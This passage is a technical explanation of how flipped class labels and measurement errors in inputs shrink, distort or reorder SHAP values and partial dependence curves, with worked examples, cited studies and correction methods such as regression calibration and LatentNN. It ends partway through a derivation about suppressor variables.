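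*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives a form of the formula that shows why classifiers often seem unharmed. If labels are flipped with probability q, the recorded probability minus ½ equals (1 − 2q) × (true probability − ½). When q is below ½, both probabilities are on the same side of ½, so the ideal classifier makes the same decisions. A small neural network in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) behaved similarly. It classified 98.4% of clean test cases correctly after training with flipped labels, compared with 99.2% without them, but its predicted probabilities became clearly less certain.

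If a laboratory knows q, it can undo the shrinkage by dividing the SHAP values by 1 − 2q. It can rarely work out q from the training data alone. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) notes that label noise generally looks the same as a real overlap between classes. For example, a recorded probability of 0.74 could come from a true 0.9 with 20% flips or from a true 0.74 with perfect labels. Having an expert check a random sample of the labels would help to distinguish the two cases.

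The shrinkage is uneven on the log-odds scale, the default for XGBoost classifiers. The table shows the effect of a 20% flip rate.

| True probability | Recorded probability | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 6.91 | 1.38 |

The recorded probability cannot exceed 0.8, so the recorded log-odds cannot exceed 1.39. Even if the log-odds of a disease rise steadily with the dose of a toxin, the PD curve of the ideal model levels off, and a reader could mistake the plateau for a biological limit.

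Label flips can also create interactions. If two risk factors each multiply a patient's odds by 9, each should add 2.20 to the log-odds whether or not the other is present. But with 20% flips, in a patient whose odds would otherwise be even, the first factor adds 1.05 and the second adds only about 0.3 more.

Label errors can also change the order of the SHAP values. When a model has two inputs, the difference between their SHAP values equals the difference between the expected prediction when only the first is known and when only the second is known. Suppose that when only a patient's blood test is known, the model predicts a probability of 0.99 with half of the reference cases and 0.5 with the other half, so the average log-odds are 2.30. When only the patient's age is known, it predicts 0.9 with every reference case, so the average is 2.20 and the blood test has the larger SHAP value.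 After 20% of the labels are flipped, the averages are 0.67 for the blood test and 1.05 for age, so age has the larger SHAP value.

One way to handle flipped labels is to use a symmetric loss function, whose values over all possible labels add up to a constant for any prediction. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* shows that with such a loss, the expected loss on flipped labels is 1 − 2q times the expected loss on true labels, plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the corresponding result for more than two classes.

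This protection makes explanations less informative. Absolute error on a predicted probability h is symmetric because the errors for the two possible labels, h and 1 − h, always add up to 1. If the positive class has probability p, the expected error is p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h. This is a straight line in h, so the best prediction is always 0 or 1, and the ideal model predicts the likelier class instead of estimating a probability. Random label flips do not change its explanation, but the explanation also shows no effect for an input that raises a patient's risk from 0.6 to 0.9.

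Suppose there are c classes and each label flips with probability q, with every other class equally likely to replace it. Oyen and colleagues' formula then gives a shrinkage factor of 1 − cq/(c − 1). For ten classes and 20% flips, the factor is 0.78, and it reaches zero only when 90% of labels flip. This noise therefore does less damage to probabilities when there are many classes.

### Flips that depend on the class

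Doctors may miss a disease more often than they wrongly diagnose it. If a true 0 becomes a 1 with probability q₀ and a true 1 becomes a 0 with probability q₁, then

$$p_{\text{rec}}=q_0+(1-q_0-q_1)\,p$$

SHAP values on the probability scale again shrink by a common factor and keep their order, but the decisions can change. If 40% of true cases go unrecorded and there are no false positives, a true probability of p becomes a recorded probability of 0.6p. With a cutoff of 0.5, the ideal model then predicts the disease only when p is above 0.83.

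For a rare outcome, a few false positives can distort an explanation in log-odds more than many missed cases do, while the reverse can hold for an explanation in probabilities. Suppose exposure to a chemical doubles the risk of a rare disease from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.70 to the log-odds. If doctors miss 40% of cases, the recorded risks are 0.6% and 1.2%. The effect shrinks by 40% on the probability scale, but the log-odds still rise by 0.70. If doctors instead find every case but wrongly diagnose 1% of healthy people, the recorded risks are 1.99% and 2.98%. The effect then shrinks by only 1% on the probability scale, but the rise in log-odds drops to 0.41.

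*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) covers the case of many classes, assuming that the chance of a particular wrong label depends only on that label, not on the true class. Each class's probability is then multiplied by the same factor, which shrinks it, and a constant specific to the class is added. In real data, some pairs of classes tend to be confused more often than others. In Oyen and colleagues' general formula, the recorded probability of a class is a weighted sum of the true probabilities of all classes. If one hawk in ten is labeled "falcon" and all other labels are correct, the recorded probability of a falcon is P(falcon) + 0.1 × P(hawk). The explanation for falcons then includes a tenth of the explanation for hawks, and the order of the inputs can change even on the probability scale.

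### Flips that depend on the inputs

If the flip rate varies with the inputs, the formula for two classes becomes

$$p_{\text{rec}}(x)=p(x)+q(x)\,[1-2p(x)]$$

The second term is a systematic error and has its own SHAP values. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 for every case, but the flip rate rises from 0 to 0.3 as a room gets darker because the labeler sees less. The recorded probability then rises from 0.1 to 0.34, and the SHAP values attribute this rise to darkness, even though darkness doesn't affect the true outcome. Flips don't change the recorded probability where the true probability is ½, and they change it most where the true class is nearly certain.

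Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, discuss label errors that run in one direction: people in low-income areas get fewer diagnoses of high blood pressure because they have less access to doctors. They simulated this by changing 30% of poor people's positive labels to negative. If half of the people in each group truly had the condition and a quarter of all people were poor, the recorded rates would be 35% for poor people and 50% for everyone else. If poverty were the model's only input, its SHAP value for a poor person would be about −11 percentage points, wrongly suggesting that poverty protects against high blood pressure.

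Decisions can stay the same even when the flip rate depends on the input. If the flip rate at each x is the same for both classes and below ½, the recorded and true probabilities are on the same side of ½. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* proves that the decision boundary stays the same under one kind of input-dependent noise. But the SHAP values can change a great deal even when no decision does, as in the dark room example, where 0.1 and 0.34 both mean "no".

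Oyen and colleagues found that accuracy can also fall. They trained small neural networks on simulated data with 100 training cases per class and up to ten classes, and varied where the flips occurred. When flips were most common far from the class boundaries, where the true class is clearest, accuracy fell significantly at overall flip rates of only 10% and 20%. This is consistent with the proof, because most labels in some regions can be wrong even when the overall rate is 10%.

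*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) also tests four methods designed for noisy labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one setting with 40% wrong labels, MixUp, which trains on blends of images, classified 86% of clean test images correctly when the label errors depended on the class and 78% when they depended on the image. The paper also reports that input-dependent noise is hard to notice during training, because networks performed similarly on the noisy training and validation sets but much worse on clean test data.

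In *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction Models*, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues studied how real labelling errors affect the ranking of a model's inputs. They used 3,931 issue reports from two open-source projects, whose labels other researchers had checked by hand. They trained random forests to predict which files contain bugs, once with the correct labels, once with the original errors and once with the same number of errors placed at random. They ranked the inputs by an importance score that predates SHAP and grouped inputs with similar scores.

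With the real errors, 80% to 85% of the inputs in the top group stayed there. The lower groups were unstable, and in one project only 18% of the inputs in the third group stayed in it. Random errors changed the ranks more than the real ones did, which is surprising given Oyen and colleagues' results. This may be partly because the best predictor of a wrong label was how often the person who filed the report had mislabelled earlier ones. The bug models did not have this as an input, so the errors were not necessarily closely related to any input.

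In a larger study, the label errors were in fact related to an input, the size of the code change. In *The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2019) examined 126,526 changes from ten projects. SZZ is an automatic method that traces a bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug. Compared with its latest version, the original version tended to label large changes as buggy and small ones as clean. Models trained on the original labels were therefore more likely to flag large changes, and developers who followed them would have read 9% to 10% more lines of code in false alarms.

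This barely showed in the AUC, the usual measure of performance. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and it averaged 99% to 100% of its value with the latest labels. The number of files changed was the most important input under all versions of SZZ, but the second and third most important could change unless the model was a random forest. Fan and colleagues' reference labels also came from an automatic method, so these results show how much the ranking of inputs depends on the labelling method, not how accurate the ranking is.

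Both studies support trusting the top of a ranking more than the middle. But a strong input can stay first while its effect shrinks, and neither study measured the size or shape of the effects.

### Memorised labels and benchmarks

Real models are trained on limited data and can memorise wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes a network trained to distinguish photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes, with 20% of the labels flipped. At first the network agreed with fewer and fewer of the wrong labels, because it was learning the general pattern and predicting the true class. Later it memorised the wrong labels individually, until it agreed with all of them. Throughout training, it was less accurate on test images than a network trained on correct labels.

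A network in the second stage no longer has the smooth shrinkage that the formula predicts. It confidently predicts the wrong label for a mislabelled training image, and the SHAP values for that image explain the wrong prediction. SHAP values computed on the training data therefore explain some memorised labels along with the pattern. Stopping the training early or using separate data for the explanation reduces this problem, but neither removes the shrinkage. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* found that models trained with robust losses can still overfit, so symmetric losses are not a complete solution either.

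Attributions also seem to be a poor way to find wrong labels. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained an image classifier on birds and dogs with 10% of the labels flipped, then compared its attributions for the mislabelled training images with those from a model trained with the correct labels. Similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every attribution method tested, where 1 means identical, so the pixels marked as important were much the same whether the label was right or wrong.

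Most benchmarks of label noise measure how well a model predicts, and the usual measures miss the changes that matter for explanations. Two examples are studies of TabPFN, a pretrained network that reads a whole training table and predicts new rows. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that with 30% of labels flipped and at least 5,000 training cases, the network nearly matched the best possible classifier. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found no drop in AUC with up to 35% of labels flipped. Random flips at a constant rate below ½ preserve both the ideal decisions and the order of the probabilities, so neither result rules out a large loss of effect size. The second study also found that the informative inputs kept the most attention, a set of weights inside the network. This is evidence about the ranking of inputs, but attention weights are not SHAP values and do not measure effect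 size.

Jackson and colleagues' benchmark is the broadest of these, covering 15 tabular datasets and 22 models. Random label flips lowered the accuracy of CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, from 85.1% to 83.6% and its AUC from 0.84 to 0.79, averaged over flip rates of 30% and 40%. Flips aimed at one group of people did more damage per flipped label. At an overall rate of about 7%, they reduced one neural network's AUC by 4.4% on average. On unemployment data, accuracy stayed near 97%, but the gap between racial groups in logistic regression's true positive rate reached 0.79.

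Jackson and colleagues measured accuracy, AUC and fairness but not explanations. Their fairness results bear on SHAP because the SHAP values of a yes-or-no decision add up to that decision minus the average decision. A gap between two groups in the rate of positive decisions is therefore the sum, over all inputs, of the gaps in their average SHAP values. When flipped labels widen the gap in positive decisions, the SHAP values of at least one input must change. The change could fall on race or on inputs correlated with it, such as income or place of residence. Training each model once on the clean labels and once on the flipped labels, then explaining both versions with the same reference data, would show which inputs are affected.

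## Errors in the measured inputs

Random errors in a measured target average out, but random errors in an input do not, even with unlimited data, because a model compares cases by their recorded values. Suppose a model predicts plant growth from water meter readings. Some plants with very high readings got a lot of water, while others got an ordinary amount and had a large positive error. On average, the plants with high readings got less water than the meter shows, so they grew less than they would have with the recorded amount. Plants with very low readings got more water on average than the meter shows. The model therefore finds too small a difference in growth between high and low readings.

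Let X be the true input and W = X + U the recorded one, where the error U averages zero and is independent of X. This is classical error, which imprecise instruments typically produce. Suppose also that once X is known, the error gives no further information about the target. An ideal model then learns

$$E[Y\mid W=w]=E[f(X)\mid W=w],$$

the average of the true regression function f over all the true values that could have produced the reading w. A larger sample gives a better estimate of this average, but it doesn't turn the average back into f.

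### The attenuation factor

If the true relationship is a straight line with slope b, the slope of the best-fitting line for the recorded data is the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. The error does not affect the covariance, but it adds its own variance to the denominator:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}=b\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(U)}=\lambda b$$

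The attenuation factor λ is the share of the recorded variance that comes from variation in the true values. The slope of the PD line falls from b to λb, and the SHAP value of a case with reading w becomes λb(w − w̄). If the true value X and the measurement error U are normally distributed, the ideal model is a straight line with slope λb, so boosted trees and neural networks shrink the effect just as linear regression does.

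The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the errors, and λ = 1/(1 + 1/SNR²). The table shows the effect on a true slope of 2 when the data are normally distributed.

| SNR | λ | PD slope | Mean absolute SHAP, as a share of its error-free value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 71% |

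The mean absolute SHAP value shrinks by a factor of √λ instead of λ, because errors also spread out the recorded values. If a laboratory explains the same model with error-free measurements, these don't correct the slope the model learned from noisy data, but they remove the extra spread, so the mean absolute SHAP value shrinks by the full factor of λ.

The ranking of inputs by mean absolute SHAP value depends partly on how precisely each input was measured. If two independent inputs have equal effects and equal true spread, but one has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 and the other a ratio of 1, the first has a mean absolute SHAP value 40% larger.

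As with the noisy water meter earlier, a test set from the same instrument can't reveal the problem, and it makes the true slope look worse than the shrunken one. A model with the true slope b turns each measurement error U into a prediction error of bU. With an SNR of 1 and no other sources of scatter, its mean squared error is twice that of the model with the shrunken slope. A scientist who chooses between the models by test error will therefore choose the shrunken slope.

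Large samples don't remove the bias from measurement error either. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that they solve the problem as the first of five myths about measurement error. A larger sample can make up for the precision lost to noisy inputs, although this may take 50 times as many cases when the measurements are poor, and the more precise estimate is still biased.

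### Curves and thresholds

When the relationship is curved, the model averages f over a range of true values, which flattens bends and blurs steps. Let X be standard normal and λ = 0.5, so the errors vary as much as the true values. Among cases with reading w, the true values then average w/2 and have a variance of ½. If f(x) = x², the ideal model learns

$$E[X^2\mid W=w]=\tfrac14 w^2+\tfrac12,$$

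which has a quarter of the true curvature. For normal data in general, a straight line keeps λ of its slope and a parabola keeps λ² of its curvature. The product of two independent inputs keeps λ₁λ₂ of its coefficient, so noisy inputs hide interactions more than they hide separate effects. Narrow features suffer most. With λ = 0.5, the wave sin(3x) becomes twice as wide and loses about 90% of its height.

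A threshold also moves. Suppose a toxin has no effect up to x = 1 and always causes an illness above it, with x measured in standard deviations from the average dose. The ideal model learns the probability that the true dose exceeds 1:

$$P(X>1\mid W=w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w-2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The jump at x = 1 becomes a gradual rise that reaches 8% at w = 0, 24% at w = 1, 50% at w = 2 and 92% at w = 4. A reader who takes the middle of the rise as the threshold would report 2, twice the true value. Only 8% of the readings are above 2, so the reader may instead see no threshold, only a risk that grows faster at high doses.

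The midpoint moves because a reading of 2 corresponds to an average true dose of 1. With normal data, a threshold at distance t from the mean appears at distance t/λ. A threshold at the mean therefore blurs but does not move, while one far from the mean can move beyond the range of the data. With an SNR of 3, a threshold at 1 moves only to 1.11.

*Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* discusses substances whose toxic effects seemed to have a threshold in animals but followed a straight line without one in human studies. Some researchers attributed the difference to variation among people, since averaging over many different individual thresholds gives a smooth response. The paper argues that errors in the recorded exposure would also smooth out a threshold. Its critics reply that flexible curves have found thresholds despite extreme measurement error.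 Both can be right, because a curve may still bend visibly after averaging, but the calculation above shows that the bend is not enough to locate the threshold.

### Credit that moves to a proxy

When a model has several inputs, measurement error in one can change the explanation of another. Suppose plant growth Y equals soil moisture X₁ plus random noise. Air humidity X₂ has no effect on growth, but its correlation with soil moisture is 0.8. Both inputs have a variance of 1. A model trained on exact measurements has coefficients of 1 for moisture and 0 for humidity.

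Now replace the moisture probe with a cheap one whose errors also have a variance of 1, while humidity is still exact. The readings W₁ have a variance of 2, and the best coefficients solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}b_1\\b_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix holds the variances and covariance of the recorded inputs, and the right-hand side holds their covariances with growth.

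| | Coefficient, exact probe | Coefficient, cheap probe | Mean absolute SHAP, exact probe | Mean absolute SHAP, cheap probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 1 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Air humidity | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.47 |

Humidity now ranks first, although changing it would not affect growth. Among plants with the same probe reading, those in more humid air tend to have wetter soil and grow more, so humidity helps the model predict growth. The SHAP values accurately reflect this pattern in the recorded data but misrepresent what causes growth.

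Moisture's coefficient falls to 0.26 instead of 0.50 because humidity already accounts for most of the real variation in moisture. Humidity leaves only 0.36 of moisture's variance unexplained, while the probe's error variance is 1, and 0.36/1.36 is 0.26. A good proxy thus makes the attenuation of a noisy input worse. Even with an SNR of 3, moisture's slope shrinks by 24%, compared with 10% if moisture were the only input, and humidity gets a coefficient of 0.19.

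In a linear model of this kind, with normal data, the proxy overtakes the cause when the square of their correlation exceeds λ. The proxy then predicts the true cause better than the instrument's reading does. For a correlation of 0.8, the threshold is λ = 0.64, or an SNR of about 1.3.

The sign of an effect can change as well. Suppose humid air harms the plants, so that Y = X₁ − 0.3X₂ plus noise. The cheap probe adds the same 0.59 to the coefficient for humidity, which becomes +0.29. The PD line for humidity then slopes upwards, even though humidity reduces growth.

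Input errors that are unrelated to the outcome can still exaggerate an effect. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* cites a review that found seven ways this can happen, and lists as a misperception the belief, held by many scientists, that input errors only weaken effects. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* works through hypothetical cases that it describes as within the range of typical studies in nutrition and epidemiology.

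The same thing happens when scientists add a confounder to a model to block its influence. If they measure the confounder with error, they block only part of its influence. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested this with networks that estimated the effect of an image while controlling for another variable. As the sample grew, the bias kept shrinking if the control variable was exact but levelled off if it was noisy. When the control variable was pure noise, the bias was the same as without any control.

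### Berkson error

Some input errors, called Berkson errors, leave the slope of a straight line intact. Suppose a greenhouse pump is set to deliver a certain amount of water, but leaks and uneven pipes make the amount each plant gets vary around that setting. The true amount is then the recorded setting plus an error, X = W + U, where U is independent of W rather than X. Plants with a setting of w get w on average, so a line fitted to the recorded settings keeps its full slope.

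Berkson error often comes from averages. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes studies that assign a group's average exposure to each member, though the members' true exposures vary around it. Studies of workers may take these averages from a job exposure matrix, a table of typical exposures for each job. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* notes that true values vary more than recorded ones under Berkson error and less under classical error.

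The table compares classical and Berkson error for normally distributed data. The true input and the classical error each have a variance of 1, and the Berkson error has a variance of ½.

| True relationship | Ideal model, classical error | Ideal model, Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5w | w |
| x² | 0.25w² + 0.5 | w² + 0.5 |
| Step at x = 1 | Gradual rise with its midpoint at w = 2 | Gradual rise with its midpoint at w = 1 |

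Berkson error blurs the threshold but doesn't move it. It also lowers the input's rank. For the straight line, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.56 in both columns, compared with 0.80 for exact data. Classical error reduces this value by flattening the slope, and Berkson error by narrowing the spread of the recorded values. A ranking therefore can't show which kind of error is present, but a PD curve from a small set of exact measurements could.

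Group averages are safe to use only if they are precise and the differences within each group are unrelated to the model's other inputs. An average of a few noisy readings contains classical error too. For the second condition, a study might assign everyone in a district the same pollution level even though poorer people live closer to the main road. Income then predicts the part of the exposure that the average leaves out, and the model attributes some of the effect of pollution to income. For a classifier, even pure Berkson error makes an S-shaped probability curve less steep, because averaging the curve over a range of true values spreads out its rise.

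### Misclassified categories

When an input is a category, its errors can't be independent of the true value, for the same reason as with class labels. If there are two categories, random mistakes still shrink the effect, by an amount that depends on how common each category is. Suppose 10% of the records are wrong. If half of all patients smoke, the difference between recorded smokers and non-smokers is 80% of the true difference. If only a tenth smoke, half of the recorded smokers are really non-smokers, and the difference falls to 49% of the true one.

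When an input has three or more categories, recording errors can make a category with no effect appear to have one. Suppose equal numbers of plants get no fertiliser, a low dose or a high dose, and only the high dose works, adding 10 cm. If the records list 20% of the high-dose plants as low-dose, the low-dose group appears to gain 1.7 cm. The PD plot then rises with each dose, although the low dose does nothing. Van Smeden and colleagues list this as an exception to the rule that errors weaken effects. They also warn against dividing a noisy measurement into categories to make it more robust, because an error that was unrelated to the outcome can become related to it within the categories.

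An error that depends on the outcome is more dangerous, because the recorded input then carries information about the outcome that the true input does not. For example, patients with a disease may search their memories harder for past exposures than healthy people do. Recording the input before the outcome occurs does not always prevent this. Van Smeden and colleagues note that people with a strong family history of a disease may report that history more accurately and are also more likely to fall ill later.

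### Stars with noisy spectra

Astronomers often train models to estimate a property of a star, such as its iron content, from its spectrum (its brightness at many wavelengths). Each wavelength is one input, or pixel. These models tend to predict too low for iron-rich stars and too high for iron-poor ones. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) attributes this to attenuation.

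Ting first simulated 1 to 100 independent inputs at a time. Each coefficient shrank by its own λ, and adding inputs did not reduce the shrinkage. But the pixels of a real spectrum are correlated, because more iron in a star darkens many wavelengths together. Their measurement errors are largely independent, so the errors partly cancel when a model averages over such pixels.

Ting tested this on artificial spectra in which only the iron content varied. The table gives the slope of the predicted against the true iron content, where 1 means no attenuation. The SNR here is the star's total brightness divided by the size of the errors, as is usual in astronomy. Iron changes the brightness by at most about 10%, so at an SNR of 10 the errors are as large as the strongest signal.

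| Pixels used | SNR 100 | SNR 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.85 |

Elements such as potassium have only about one strong line in these spectra, and with a single pixel the slope was 0.72 even at an SNR of 30. The protection also weakened when other properties of the stars varied, because the pixel values then no longer changed together. With 100 pixels and an SNR of 100, the slope fell to 0.97 when temperatures varied by up to ±500 K, and to 0.81 at up to ±2,000 K.

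Correlated inputs reduce the effect of measurement error on a model's predictions, but they don't correct the explanation of each input. Suppose a model has ten readings of the same quantity, each with an independent error and an SNR of 1. The coefficients add up to 0.91 of the true slope, but each reading gets only 0.09. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value would place all ten far below a single exact input with the same effect. Adding the ten SHAP values for each case before taking the absolute value works better, giving the group a mean absolute value of 0.76, close to the 0.80 of an exact measurement.

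In a second paper, Ting tested whether attenuation also affects neural networks. Ting trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 noisy readings from the line y = 2x. The slope of its predictions against the true values was 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of the correct slope at SNRs of 0.3, 1 and 3 respectively, in line with the formula for linear regression. Penalising large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, made no difference.

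The practical consequences are most serious for rare objects. In Ting's example, the training stars average −1 on a logarithmic scale of metal content. With ten informative pixels and errors of 10%, the model would predict about −1.5 for a very metal-poor star at −2, and astronomers could assign the star to the wrong part of the galaxy.

### Questionnaires and test scores

Psychologists call λ the reliability of a measurement. It is often much lower in psychology than in astronomy, since questionnaires and short tests give different results from one day to the next. *Machine Learning and Psychological Research* argues that machine learning has disappointed in much of psychology because errors in the inputs keep algorithms from modelling nonlinear relationships.

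*Latent trait or sum score* describes a simulation in which the true relationship was nonlinear but the inputs were unreliable. Random forests did no better than ordinary regression, and neither found the true shape of the relationship. Raising the sample from 4,000 to 100,000 cases barely improved the predictions.

The formulas for curves explain this result. With normal data and λ = 0.5, a noisy input can explain half of the variation caused by a straight-line effect, but only a quarter of the variation caused by a parabola. Noise therefore reduces a flexible model's advantage over a straight line. Unless the input is reliable, a straight PD curve doesn't show that the true relationship is linear, and neither does a linear model that predicts as well as a flexible one.

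*The Effect of Feature Reliability on the Generalization of Machine Learning Models* (Zhang, 2024) examines overfitting in two sets of student records, one covering 607 students in a programming course and the other 1,730 students in Shanghai. Zhang trained models on either the more reliable or the less reliable half of the inputs. The gap between training and test performance was usually larger with the less reliable half, especially for random forests and XGBoost. The two halves also measured different things, so reliability may not be the only cause. But the result fits the theory, because input errors leave more unexplained scatter for a flexible model to memorise.

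Few of these studies looked at explanations directly. *The impact of measurement error on prediction rule ensembles for classification* (Brillaki, 2019) is an exception. A rule ensemble predicts with a short list of if-then rules taken from decision trees, so the list is the explanation. Brillaki simulated data from known rules and added errors to the inputs. The predictions got worse, and the algorithm selected wrong rules.

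### Regression calibration

If scientists know how large the errors are, they can correct for them. Regression calibration replaces each noisy reading with the best estimate of the true value behind it:

1. Measure the input a second time in at least some of the cases. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the correlation between the readings is λ.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the second reading from the first reading and all the other inputs. Since the error in the second reading averages zero, this also predicts the true value.
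3. Train the main model on these predictions instead of the original readings.

In a linear model with one noisy input, this means dividing the slope by λ, or by a smaller factor when other inputs explain part of that input's true value.

*Correction methods for measurement error in epidemiologic research* (Nab, 2023) gives an example from a maternity hospital. With one blood pressure reading per woman and adjustment for age, a 10 mmHg rise was associated with a 1.18 µmol/L increase in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Four readings taken half an hour apart showed a reliability of about 0.6. Calibration raised the estimate to 2.04 and widened its 95% confidence interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23, because it removes bias but can't restore the lost information.

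Nab also simulated many combinations of reliability and sample size in which the error variance was known or could be estimated from repeated readings. The median bias was 0.8% after regression calibration and −19% after simulation-extrapolation, which adds extra noise and extrapolates back to zero noise. The simulations used linear and logistic regressions, so they don't show how well calibration works with boosted trees.

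Calibration turns classical error into Berkson error, because the true values now vary around the estimates. For normally distributed data, it restores the slope of a line and the curvature of a parabola in the explanations. It also moves the midpoint of the toxin's threshold from 2 back to 1, but the threshold stays blurred.

For a single noisy input that is unrelated to the others, calibration only rescales the horizontal axis of the PD plot. Each case gets the same prediction as before, so the SHAP values and the ranking don't change. If the effect is linear and the data are normal, dividing the input's mean absolute SHAP value by √λ estimates how important the input would be if it were measured perfectly. Dividing by λ would overcorrect, because the recorded values are more spread out than the true ones.

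With a proxy, calibration does change the SHAP values. In the soil example, the best estimate of moisture is 0.26 times the probe reading plus 0.59 times the humidity, each measured from its average. An ideal model trained on this estimate and on humidity has coefficients of 1 and 0, and the mean absolute SHAP values become 0.68 and 0, so the cause ranks first again. However, the estimate has a correlation of 0.93 with humidity, so a flexible algorithm with limited data could still assign some of the estimate's effect to humidity.

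Calibration requires information that the main data set doesn't contain. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains that repeated measurements are enough only if the errors are random. People who understate how much they eat will probably do so both times, so the two reports will agree. Detecting this kind of error requires measuring at least some of the participants with a different, better instrument. The review also warns that leaving important inputs out of the calibration step causes bias.

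Only a minority of published papers adjust their estimates for measurement error, according to STRATOS, an international collaboration on statistical methods for observational studies.

### LatentNN

Ting proposed a correction for neural networks called LatentNN. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights and treats the inputs as fixed. LatentNN also adjusts the inputs. Each training case i gets an estimated true input zᵢ, which starts at the recorded value wᵢ, and training minimizes

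$$\sum_i\frac{\bigl(y_i-\hat f(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sigma_y^2}+\sum_i\frac{(w_i-z_i)^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

where σₓ and σ_y are the standard deviations of the errors in the input and the target. The first term moves each zᵢ to where the network predicts the target well, and the second keeps it close to the reading. If the instrument is precise, σₓ is small and the inputs hardly move. For a straight line, the method reduces to Deming regression, which dates from the 1940s.

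In tests with one input and an SNR of 1, an ordinary network learned half the true slope, while LatentNN recovered nearly all of it on average. With one input, the PD curve is the fitted function, so LatentNN's correction applies directly to the PD curve. The table gives the same measure, the slope of predicted against true values, for tests with several inputs that all reflected one underlying quantity.

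| Inputs | SNR | Ordinary network | LatentNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 or more | 1 | Below 1, but closer to it with more inputs | 0.9 |
| 10 or more | 2 or higher | Below 1, but closer to it with more inputs | About 1 |

On artificial spectra with errors of up to 10%, LatentNN kept the slope at about 0.95 or higher with 10 or 30 pixels. With 3 pixels and errors of 10%, it raised the slope only from 0.2 to 0.5. Ting considers the method reliable when the signal-to-noise ratio is at least about 2.

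These tests measured the network's predictions, not how much each input contributed to them. Ting also chose the settings that brought the slope closest to 1 on a validation set, instead of the usual choice, the settings with the smallest prediction error. That is reasonable here because correcting the slope makes predictions from noisy readings less accurate, but for the same reason, standard tuning could undo the correction.

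LatentNN requires the sizes of both errors, σₓ and σ_y. Understating σₓ leaves some attenuation, and overstating it can make the slope too steep. It is easy to get σ_y wrong because it must cover all the scatter around the curve, including the effects of unrecorded causes. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the true input, its error and the scatter in the target all have a variance of 1. Deming regression with σₓ = σ_y = 1 then gives the correct slope. Counting only the target's measurement error and setting σ_y to 0.5 raises the estimate to 1.65. Ting suggests estimating some additional scatter during training, but did not test this.

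The method also requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, so that training can adjust the inputs in small steps. This excludes decision trees and models built from them, including XGBoost and random forests. Regression calibration is more practical for those models. Both methods require that someone has measured the instrument's error.

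## Dependent inputs, shared noise and unrealistic combinations

So far, we have assumed that each input's measurement error is unrelated to the other inputs. But instruments in the same room often share a disturbance, and a model can then use one instrument's reading to remove the shared noise from another's. Dependence between inputs causes problems even without measurement error, because PD and marginal SHAP can combine values that never occur together.

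### A thermometer that corrects a detector

Suppose a detector measures the concentration of a chemical, but its reading drifts up by 2 units for every degree the room warms above 20 °C. A thermometer records the room temperature, which has no effect on the concentration. The best model is

predicted concentration = detector reading − 2 × (temperature − 20).

The SHAP value of temperature falls by 2 units per degree, and its PD curve slopes down at the same rate. If someone warms the room by a degree, the detector reads 2 units higher and the model subtracts 2, so the prediction stays the same. A reader could wrongly conclude from the slopes that heat destroys the chemical.

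The thermometer is a suppressor. Unlike a proxy that gains credit through measurement error, such as humidity in the soil example, it is not correlated with the target.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what common explanation methods do with a suppressor. Their target is a class z, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the two inputs are

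x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂.

The noises η₁ and η₂ are normal with variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of

$$\hat f(x)=\alpha x_1-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

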